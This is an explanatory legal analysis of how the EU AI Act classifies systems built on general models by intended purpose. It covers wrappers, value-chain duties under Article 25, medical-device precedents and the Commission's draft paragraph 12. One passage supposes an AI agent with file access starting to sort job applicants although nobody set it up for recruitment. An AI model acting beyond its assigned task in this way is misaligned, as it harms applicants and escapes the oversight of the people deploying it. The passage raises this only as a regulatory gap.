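# Classifying AI systems by intended purpose when the underlying models are general

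## Models, systems, wrappers and the meaning of intended purpose

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU in 2024 and amended by them in July 2026. Its duties increase with risk, and for most products the risk class depends on the use that the maker declares, known in the Act as the intended purpose. This method suits software built for one job, such as ranking job applicants. It is harder to apply when a small firm puts a web page in front of a model that somebody else trained and that can do many things. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news service MLex, asks what the purpose is of a system "designed for an infinite number of uses".

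### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. In practice it is a large file of numbers, called parameters, plus the code that runs them, and most people could not use it directly. An AI system is the usable product built around the model. EU legislators drew this distinction in *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. A developer can still put a bare model on the market through a software library or programming interface, as a download, or as a physical copy.

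The Act's binding definitions are in *Article 3*, published in the European Commission's official online text. It defines an AI system as machine-based, working with some autonomy, and inferring from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" by itself. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of downstream products. *General-purpose AI models*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts such models with specialised ones that developers train for a single narrow task. The Act has no special rules for specialised models, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out. Their makers have few duties beyond giving information to a customer that builds the model into a high-risk system.

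Under the European Commission's *Recital 100*, a product counts as a general-purpose AI system when the model inside it enables it to serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT is the usual example. A firm that builds its own general-purpose model into its own product has the duties for both models and systems.

But a narrow product can also be built on a general model. Software developers use the word "wrapper" for an application that adds a thin layer to a model, usually one its developer did not train. The Act does not use the term. The layer may consist of a web page, a payment form and a fixed instruction that the site sends to the model with whatever the customer uploads. Sometimes the developer also adapts the model lightly. This takes little engineering work, but it matters legally because the interface turns a model into a system and the fixed instruction can limit what a customer can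 do with it. For example, a model that can edit any picture in any way becomes a product that does one thing when customers use it through a page with one upload box and one button.

### A chain of six actors

Many parties can be involved in providing and using a nudification app, which turns an image of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual one. In an illustrative case, one developer trains an image model and publishes it with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Another developer adapts the model and posts the new version. A third firm rents out the servers that run the adapted model. A small company builds the nudification site, writes the advertising and collects the money. An app store or a search engine brings customers, and a private user uploads a photo of someone who has not consented. In real services, one firm may fill several of these roles, and other parties,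 such as a payment company, may also be involved.

Where each of the six stands under the Act depends on a handful of definitions in Article 3.

A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore be a provider. Under Article 2 as amended, a firm outside the EU has the same duties as one inside it if it places its product on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

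A *downstream provider* is a provider of an AI system that incorporates a model, whether the provider's own or another firm's. The company behind the nudification site is a downstream provider. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

| Actor | Contribution | Position under the Act's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains and publishes the open-weight image model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, if the model is general enough |
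| Adapter | Alters the model and republishes it | Provider of a new model only if the alteration is large enough |
| Server firm | Rents out computing power | No role that clearly fits |
| Site company | Builds, advertises and sells the nudification service | Downstream provider of an AI system |
| App store or search engine | Brings customers | A store may be a distributor; a search engine is harder to place |
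| Private user | Uploads the photo | Not a deployer, because the use is personal |

The uncertain entries result from the wording of the definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model sets no numerical threshold, and it is arguable whether a model that only makes and edits pictures qualifies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that not every modification or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) creates a new model, so the adapter may not count as one. Article 3 also limits "operators" to providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. That describes an app store fairly well, but it is an awkward description of a search engine that only links to a site, and a firm that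 rents out computing power may supply no AI system at all.

Private users have no duties under the Act. Article 2(10) repeats the exception for personal use, which covers someone who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate. National criminal law may still apply to that person, and the legislators expressly left room for it.

### Purpose as the provider states it

Article 3(12) defines *intended purpose* as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this use in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The definition leaves out what the underlying model could do and what customers do with the product.

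Purpose therefore depends partly on what the provider writes, but the terms of service alone cannot settle it, because advertising also counts. If the small company's terms forbid nude images while its advertisements promise to undress anyone, both are evidence of purpose, and Article 3(12) does not rank one above the other.

The definition also applies only to AI systems, so a model on its own has no intended purpose under the Act, whatever its developer writes in the notes accompanying the download. In the illustrative chain, the site company is therefore the first to set an intended purpose in the Act's sense, three steps after training.

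*Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, in Article 3(13), is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". For example, if a clothing shop offers a tool that shows customers in swimwear, and some of them get it to produce nude pictures of other people, that is misuse the shop could have foreseen. An identical picture made on the nudification site falls within that site's intended purpose.

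Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so foreseeable misuse does not by itself put it in that class. Foreseeable misuse can, however, bring a system under the new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent.

White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition of misuse relies on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party sets it. Article 3(12) answers most of this objection by naming the provider. The objection is stronger when there is a chain of companies, because the model developer, the adapter and the site company may each describe a different use. Since purpose belongs to a system, the site company's description ought to determine the site's class, and what the others wrote about their models would then not affect it.

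### Where the idea comes from

The AI Act's drafters took the concept of intended purpose from EU product-safety law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, the common set of rules that the EU applies to products from toys to medical devices. The framework rests on a decision and a regulation from 2008, and a 2019 regulation on market surveillance reinforces it. Under Article 74(1) of the AI Act, references to a "product" in the 2019 regulation include AI systems. The Commission's handbook on these rules, the *Blue Guide* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), has a section on intended use and foreseeable misuse that covers products generally.

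*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the framework, legislators set essential requirements and standards bodies turn them into technical detail. The provider defines the purpose in the instructions for use, and the deployer of a high-risk system must keep to it. Nobody can test a product against every use, so the manufacturer names one and shows that the product is safe for it. The AI Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so performance can't be measured without one, which is a problem for a general-purpose system.

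The closest precedent for the AI Act's definition of intended purpose comes from EU medical device law. The 1993 directive on medical devices defined intended purpose as the use indicated by the manufacturer's labelling, instructions or promotional material, and it sorted devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to that purpose. The AI Act's definition follows the same pattern but adds technical documentation to the list of sources.

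The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), which lawyers call *Snitem*, shows how a product's purpose can decide its legal status. According to Minssen, Mimler and Mak's *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, it was the EU court's first decision on when stand-alone software is a medical device. A French decree required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology firms, and Philips France asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree. They argued that some of this software already carried the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and that member states may not put further obstacles in the way of a medical device with that marking. The case therefore depended on whether prescription software was a medical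 device.

The judges held that software is a medical device only if the purpose "defined by the manufacturer" is specifically medical, a point they took from *Brain Products* (2012). Use in a medical setting is not enough. Software that compares a patient's data with the drugs the doctor is considering, and warns of contraindications, interactions or excessive doses, has a medical purpose and is a medical device, even though it never acts on the human body. A program that only archives patient records, or gives the doctor the generic name of a drug, is not a medical device. Where a package contains both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones fall under the directive.

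*Snitem* is also relevant to general AI models because the judges relied on a 2007 recital under which general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because somebody uses it in healthcare. Legislators had thus already considered software with no particular purpose and excluded it from device law. Excluding a spreadsheet used on a hospital ward does little harm, but it is less obvious that the same approach suits a model that can produce a realistic nude of any person in a photograph.

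The judges also looked beyond the manufacturer's label and inferred the medical purpose largely from what the software did with patient data. The court made function an explicit part of the test on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about blank hospital wristbands whose maker cited statistics on medication errors in its brochure. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the court gave weight to such material only where it describes the product's use, and also required that the product objectively perform a medical function. The wristbands only identified patients, so they were not medical devices. Osborne Clarke adds that a manufacturer cannot take a true medical device outside the rules by deleting the medical language. That is hard to reconcile with a two-part test unless an authority may infer purpose from function.

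The blank wristbands are also a little like models that somebody else will adapt. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* observes that the possibility of later printing and customisation did not affect the wristbands' classification at the point of supply, though Sidley sees limited lessons in this for customised products. However, the ruling interprets medical device law, which has its own list of medical functions, and applying it to the AI Act is an inference.

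### The Act's tiers, history and dates

The Act has four tiers for AI systems. Article 5 prohibits certain practices. High-risk systems are lawful but subject to strict duties, including risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and conformity assessment; *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists them in full. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 52*, a system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose falls in a pre-defined area. Annex III lists eight such areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A provider may rebut an Annex III classification by documenting that the system poses no significant risk. Below the high-risk tier, some systems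 have only transparency duties, such as marking generated content, and the rest have no specific obligations.

The legislators fixed these levels in advance by what *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract risk assessment. A use that they did not list is not high-risk under Annex III, however harmful it turns out to be. Making nude pictures of people without their consent falls under none of the eight listed areas. Declaring this as a site's intended purpose would therefore not have made the site high-risk, which helps to explain why the legislators later turned to a ban.

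The structure dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which sorted systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk. Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I* reproduces the proposal's definition of intended purpose, which already had its present wording. The proposal had no provisions on general-purpose models. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* recounts that these were added during the negotiations as generative AI spread. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and they reached a deal on 9 December 2023. By the final votes, on 13 March and 21 May 2024, the text had a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that depend on what a model can do. This chapter supplements the rules on uses.

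The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes, which led to the Digital Omnibus on AI of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This amending law added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. It also tied the safety-component route more closely to purpose, because a component now counts as having a safety function if the provider means it to protect people or property from harm. A component whose failure would endanger people still qualifies, whatever the provider intended.

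The current dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026:

- The bans on intimate and child abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026.
- The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.
- The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

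Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The deferral also helps providers whose products are already on sale. A provider that lawfully marketed a type of high-risk system before the relevant date may generally keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

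## The case for placing duties on whoever gives a model its purpose

An AI model has no intended purpose under the Act until somebody builds it into a system. On one view, whoever builds the system should carry the main legal duties, because the choice of purpose creates most of the risk. The model maker would have few duties beyond explaining the model to the developers who build on it. Article 25 of the Act, on responsibilities along the value chain, applies much of this view to high-risk systems.

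### Why the app developer

The harm a general chat model can do depends on how it is used. The same model can turn a chef's notes into a menu or rank job applicants. A mistake in the menu gives a diner the wrong description of a soup, but if the model marks down applicants with foreign surnames, they may miss out on one job after another. The app developer chooses which of these tasks to sell.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, makes a similar argument from control and foreseeability, two of his four principles for dividing duties (the others are benefit and capability). The maker of a general model controls its architecture, training data and built-in safety measures, and can foresee general dangers, such as a tendency to produce disinformation. But it cannot ensure that a person supervises the finished product in each customer's office, so Teichmann leaves that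 task to the organisation that runs the system.

Testing is also more manageable when duties fall on whoever gives a model its purpose. A model maker that had to prove its model fit for every high-risk use would need separate tests for hiring, exam marking, border control and much else, even though most of its customers might do none of these things. A firm that sells hiring software has to test only for hiring, and it can ask recruiters what a good shortlist looks like.

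Industry groups made this case while the Act was still a draft. In September 2022, BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for enterprise software companies, led ten associations in opposing proposals to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. BSA (2022) said the change would "place virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and harm open-source development in Europe. Morrison (2022) reported in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* that BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi wanted compliance duties to go to the entities best placed to meet them. A year later, about fifteen associations asked the negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and regulate "building blocks" lightly, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

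The associations did not get the exclusion they wanted, since the 2024 Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. BSA has continued to argue for separate roles. In a September 2024 presentation to a Colorado task force, BSA (2024) praised the state's AI law for focusing on high-risk uses and distinguishing developers from deployers. It also asked for clearer roles along the chain, because the law might cover companies that do not develop high-risk AI. BSA's members include leading AI and cloud companies, and moving duties to their customers also moves costs to those customers. The argument therefore needs support from people with less at stake.

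Academic defenders ask more of model makers than the 2022 statement did. Teichmann wants those who train general models to have duties of transparency and safety, while those who adapt or deploy them manage the risks of the particular use. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, hopes that clearer rules will make responsibility follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". His paper, *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act*, was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. The series it belongs to also had industry support or input, from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Dividing duties in this way is more persuasive than excluding model makers entirely, because an app developer can hardly manage the risks of a model if its maker discloses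 nothing about it.

### How Article 25 transfers the provider's duties

Article 25(1) gives the status of provider, with all the duties that come with it, to certain companies further down the chain from the original developer. The European Commission's help site reproduces the current text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. Under that text, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider in any of three situations:

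- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two companies may divide the duties differently by contract.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that is already on the market, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

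The second situation depends on the meaning of "substantial". In the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, a substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose the provider assessed.

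Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. He is less sure about a retailer that only adjusts the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page. Changes are judged against the first assessment, so a vendor that defines that assessment's scope broadly leaves more room for later changes and partly determines who will have to pay for a new assessment.

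The third situation matters most for general models. A company can become the provider by offering the system for a listed high-risk use, even if it makes no technical changes.

Article 25(2) then ends the first provider's responsibility for "that specific AI system". The first provider keeps its duties for the original product, which other customers still use, and it must cooperate closely with the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the duty to cooperate more precise. Where relevant, the first provider must now disclose known limitations and failure modes, give targeted access for testing and validation, and supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance.

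The first provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is untidily drafted, because it sets aside "this paragraph", which also contains the sentence that ends the first provider's responsibility. On a literal reading, a company that forbids high-risk use would remain a provider of the altered system alongside the company that altered it. However, the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documents, so it probably means that the new provider takes over alone and without help.

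Article 25(4) deals separately with suppliers, which contribute to a high-risk system without being its provider, for example by testing or retraining a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* reproduces the legislators' reasoning that these companies play an important role and should give the provider the help it needs. The provider and the supplier must agree in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of supplies this requirement covers.

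Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt from the written agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source. The developer of an open-weight general model therefore appears to owe an agreement to every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies it doesn't know about. This seems impractical for a model anyone can download, unless the developer attaches standard terms to the licence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms, although the sentence allowing this still lists only tools, services, components and processes.

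The amendments also allow authorities to fine companies that breach Article 25(2) or (4). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend the cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. None of this binds anyone in recruitment yet, because Article 25 is among the rules deferred to December 2027 for Annex III uses. Arguments about how well the article works are therefore based on its wording and on worked examples.

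### A CV-screening tool built on a chat system

Schnurr considers a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prewritten prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company has changed the purpose of a general system in a way that makes it high-risk. Under Article 25(1)(c), the company therefore becomes the provider of the tool. The chat company remains the provider of its chat system and the model inside it.

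The company would also be the provider if it had built on the bare model, but for a different reason. Article 25(1)(c) would not apply, because it concerns systems and a model alone is not a system. Teichmann classes a software firm that integrates a general model into an HR screening system as an integrator, which makes it the provider of a system under the ordinary definition. But there is then no earlier system provider, so the firm cannot rely on the duty to cooperate in Article 25(2).

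The company could not avoid the high-risk rules by calling its shortlist preparation for a human decision. Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their work history profiles them. If a provider wrongly classifies its product as not high-risk, a market surveillance authority can overrule it.

The company must then document the tool as a whole. According to Teichmann, the technical documentation and instructions for use mainly cover the specific context of use, how the model fits into the product, how the complete system performs, how humans oversee it and the limits on its deployment. For a CV tool, this would mean stating which kinds of job it suits, how often it overlooks good candidates, whether its errors affect some groups more than others, and how a recruiter can overrule it. The company must also run a risk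 management system and design the tool to keep logs automatically. It carries out the conformity assessment itself, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need an outside body to do it.

To check for discrimination, the company may need to know the ethnic origin or health status of the people in its test data. The new Article 4a permits providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The company must restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

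The rules on data quality fit this business less well. Article 10 sets standards for training, validation and test data, but only those for test data apply where a developer does not use techniques that involve training a model. A company that only writes prompts does no training itself, but its product depends entirely on a model that somebody else trained. If the full rules apply, the company must vouch for the quality of data it has never seen.

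It has three possible grounds for demanding help from the company behind the chat system.

| Legal basis | What the screening company can ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | Information about the general model for companies that build it into their own systems | Open-source models may have lighter documentation duties |
| Article 25(2) | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, access for testing | No help if the first provider has ruled out high-risk use; trade secrets keep their protection |
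| Article 25(4) | A written agreement on information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance | The two companies have to settle the details themselves |

Suppose the chat company's terms forbid high-risk uses and the screening company builds its hiring tool anyway. The screening company becomes the provider, but because of those terms, Article 25(2) doesn't entitle it to any help from the chat company. Article 25(4) has no such exception, so the screening company could argue that the chat company still owes it a written agreement. The chat company would answer that it never agreed to supply a part for a hiring tool, and it could close the account. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which could settle the question.

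An employer that buys the finished tool also has duties, as its deployer. Article 26, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires the employer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. The employer controls all of these matters, and the purpose-based view says the law should divide duties according to what each party controls.

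The division is less clear when nobody builds a dedicated tool. Schnurr also considers a company that gives the general chat system to all its staff as an office assistant. Some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and others ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates but still rank them by hand. It is uncertain whether these uses change the system's purpose, and the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification also bear on this question. A low threshold for finding a change of purpose would make many ordinary customers providers of high-risk systems, while a high threshold could let the same comparison of candidates escape the rules because no one had written down a purpose for it.

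AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse. An agent with access to a company's files might start sorting job applicants even though nobody set it up for recruitment. If duties fall on whoever gave the model its purpose, they may fall on nobody in such a case. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a system whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

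### Knowledge and bargaining power

Critics of this view can point out that the app developer is often the smallest company in the chain and knows the least about the model. The CV firm may have five employees. It has not seen the training data or the model maker's internal test results, and it probably bought access on standard terms it could not negotiate. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents widen the existing information gaps between model makers, system providers and deployers, and that duties relying on disclosure by providers do not adequately address responsibility spread across many companies.

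The gap also reopens whenever the model changes. In one variant of Schnurr's retailer example, the vendor replaces the general model inside its screening tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first conformity assessment anticipated. A small firm that rents access to a model may be in a weaker position than that vendor, because the chat company can replace the model and the firm may find out afterwards, when its test results no longer apply to its current product.

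Defenders can answer that a firm can find out how its own product behaves without understanding the inside of the model. The CV firm can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, count how often the ranking changes, and repeat the test after each update. The training data might explain a bias, but the firm can detect it without that data, and can withdraw the tool if it can't correct the bias. A company that can't check whether its hiring software discriminates arguably shouldn't sell it, however small the company is, because applicants bear the harm regardless of its size.

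The European Union has also reduced the paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies may submit their technical documentation in a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept, and every provider may scale its quality management to its size. The 2026 version of Article 25(2) helps more, because it lists what the model company owes a small firm, and the model company risks a fine if it refuses. The small firm is better off with these rights than relying on the model company's goodwill, though it must still enforce them against a supplier it depends on.

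The exception for companies that rule out high-risk use weakens this reply considerably. The exception can protect companies active outside the high-risk areas, which Schnurr warns can be drawn into supporting other companies' compliance. A chat company with thousands of business customers may reasonably decline to support hiring tools. But a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to remove the duty, and the new fines give model companies a stronger reason to add one. If most of them did, small firms would have to give up high-risk products or build them without help.

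Legislators could narrow the exception so that it protects only companies that enforce their own prohibition, for example by closing the accounts of customers who openly sell hiring tools. Without this condition, a model company could keep earning money from a use it officially forbids, while its customer carried all the duties. Defenders of purpose-based allocation have good reason to support the change, because their case depends on information reaching the company that needs it.

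### A chatbot that writes scams

The other main objection concerns purposes that the legislators did not list. Suppose a seller puts a web page in front of a general language model, with a fixed instruction to write messages that appear to come from banks and delivery companies. The seller advertises the service to fraudsters, and so states its purpose more clearly than many honest companies do. Technically, the service resembles the CV tool, since both are wrappers that narrow a general model to one job.

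Fraud is not among the eight areas in Annex III, so the scam chatbot is not high-risk on that ground and Article 25(1)(c) does not apply. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that classification under the Act depends partly on what a system can do and partly on the objectives its provider defines, which may be narrower than its capabilities. A seller who narrows a general system to fraud ends up with an ordinary specific-purpose system. Article 50(2) would require its output to be marked as artificially generated, but a fraudster is unlikely to comply because the mark would defeat the point of a forged bank message.

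One of the Act's original bans might cover some of these tools. Article 5 prohibits systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot that talks to victims and tricks them into sending money fits this description fairly well, but one that drafts a letter for a criminal to send fits less well, because a person then carries out the deception.

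Gardhouse and her co-authors find that malicious misuse of AI agents gets relatively little attention in the Act, whereas the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against misuse. That code is addressed to model makers, so the fuller guidance on misuse applies to the companies that would carry the lighter burden under the purpose-based view.

Defenders have a good answer to part of this objection. The high-risk rules exist to make lawful products safer, and asking a fraudster for a risk management file or a human oversight plan makes no sense. Adding fraud to Annex III would achieve little. Fraud is already a crime, and if the AI Act is to deal with scam tools at all, a ban suits them better than quality requirements. Liability law would determine whether victims could recover their losses from anyone in the chain.

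Bans take time, however. A new prohibition needs an amending law, and the Commission can add uses to Annex III on its own authority only within the eight existing areas. Legislators justified the ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent by the "proliferation" of nudification apps, so they acted only once the apps were widespread. More than a year then passed between the Commission's proposal to amend the Act and the date the ban took effect. A list of purposes will usually lag behind people looking for new ways to abuse a general model.

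The objection weakens the case for the list more than the idea that whoever chooses the purpose should answer for it. The seller of the scam chatbot chose to sell a tool for fraud and is the obvious person to hold responsible. In practice, though, such a seller may be anonymous, or may close one site and open another under a new name. Authorities would then have to turn to the companies that supply the model, the servers or the customers, but a rule based on purpose places few duties on those companies.

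## The case for treating unrestricted general systems as high-risk

When office staff use a general chat assistant to compare job applicants, perhaps nobody has written down hiring as its purpose. On a second view of responsibility, the company that sells the assistant has already chosen that purpose, because a company that sells a system as able to do anything intends every use it does not exclude. On this view, the system is high-risk unless the company rules out the uses on the Act's high-risk list.

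Treating unrestricted general systems as high-risk removes an incentive for companies to be vague about what their products are for. Suppose two products rank CVs equally well. One company advertises its product as a recruiting tool and must document it, test it and design it for human oversight. The other advertises its product as an assistant for any office task. If such a broad description counted as no purpose, the second company would have none of these duties, although applicants would face the same errors.

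Many sellers of general systems also mention human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). All of these uses relate to areas in Annex III. A company that advertises its assistant to recruiters can hardly claim that it never intended the assistant to be used for hiring.

An AI system is harder to classify when its provider promises help with "anything" and names no particular job, because intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies. Under medical device law, general software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it. The European Commission has proposed the opposite approach for AI systems without real limits, treating them as high-risk even when the provider names no high-risk use.

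### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The proposal appears in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* of 19 May 2026. The guidelines consist of a short document on general principles and two longer ones with examples, one for regulated products and one for the uses in Annex III. They are not binding, and a company could defend a different reading of the Act before the Court of Justice, which alone can interpret it authoritatively. But the national authorities that supervise providers' self-assessments would probably start from the Commission's reading.

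Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the uses they envisage and what the system can do, without leaving its scope ambiguous. Paragraph 12 covers general-purpose systems and others with several purposes. If a provider offers such a system for almost any task and setting, without consistent limits across all its materials, the Commission would count high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. DLA Piper describes this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may set a high bar for providers.

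The Commission would look for evidence of purpose in the instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. Article 3(12) does not mention contracts, terms of service or usage policies. Including them can help a provider, because a usage policy that forbids use in hiring is evidence of the provider's intent. But an exclusion in the terms of service fails if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning in effect promotes the excluded use. Limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

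Critics objected especially to the Commission's statement that a broadly presented system will be high-risk "in particular" where its capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. In paragraph 10, however, the Commission describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as, by definition, use outside the intended purpose. The two passages are consistent if foreseeability matters only when the provider has failed to set limits. Using an assistant to rank job applicants would then be misuse if its provider had properly excluded hiring, but part of its intended purpose if the provider had sold it without limits.

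The European Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026 but had not adopted a final version by early December, so paragraph 12 still reads as it did in May. The Commission's help site page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still refers to a draft awaiting formal adoption.

### Three versions of one assistant

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant that can rank job applicants. Its website offers help with any task at work, and its documents don't exclude any uses. The company can easily foresee that recruiters will paste in CVs and ask who is best. The assistant is therefore high-risk under paragraph 12, even if the company never advertises it for hiring.

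In the second version, the company keeps the website and adds a ban on hiring uses to its terms of service. If the website also shows a recruiter sorting CVs, the ban plainly fails. The result is less certain if the website never mentions recruitment, because the Commission's warning about disclaimers concerns companies whose presentation promotes the excluded use. Even then, the assistant is probably high-risk, because the limit has to appear in all the materials and a customer who reads only the website would not see it.

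The third version refuses to make hiring decisions, and its classification depends partly on what the refusal covers. In the draft, "recruitment or selection" is a broad concept. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) lists generating job descriptions and scoring CVs for suitability as examples, even where a human recruiter makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the draft human involvement does not affect classification. Scoring each applicant out of ten would therefore still be a high-risk use, even if the assistant declined to choose one. The company would also have to block scoring and ranking, and possibly the drafting of job descriptions, which is ordinary office work.

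The company would also have to change its website. Paragraph 12 does not mention technical safeguards, so making the software refuse certain uses may not help a company that still advertises an assistant for everything. Its advertising would contradict the refusal recorded in its technical documentation.

To stay out of the high-risk class, the company would have to exclude every use listed in Annex III that customers could foreseeably make of its assistant, not just hiring. The list also includes marking exams and assessing people's creditworthiness, and a general assistant can attempt both.

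### The software industry's objection

Business groups warned during the consultation that the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk (Borak, 2026). The disagreement predates the draft. Bitkom (2023), Germany's digital industry association, asked legislators not to impose requirements on AI systems that "do not have an intended purpose" and to rely on cooperation along the value chain instead. Bitkom thus assumed that some general systems have no purpose, whereas the Commission now assumes that they have every purpose their providers do not rule out. Hermanns and colleagues (2024) took a position between these, considering both capabilities and the provider's objectives. In July 2025, ten months before the draft appeared, BSA (2025) cautioned the Commission against treating all flexible or multi-use AI as inherently high-risk.

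BSA has also made the fullest case against paragraph 12. Its consultation response of 15 July, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argued that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. Its September paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...* (2026), argues that because a general-purpose system can by nature serve many purposes, "no provider can technically foreclose every foreseeable high-risk use". If a system is high-risk whenever its provider fails to do so, the paper argues, the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a test of capability. BSA thinks a change of this size does not belong in guidance.

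BSA would instead make the customer responsible, arguing that a company that uses a general assistant for hiring has changed the assistant's purpose. The original provider may be unable to control or even see that use. BSA adds that a provider has to classify its system when putting it on the market, before anyone has used it for hiring.

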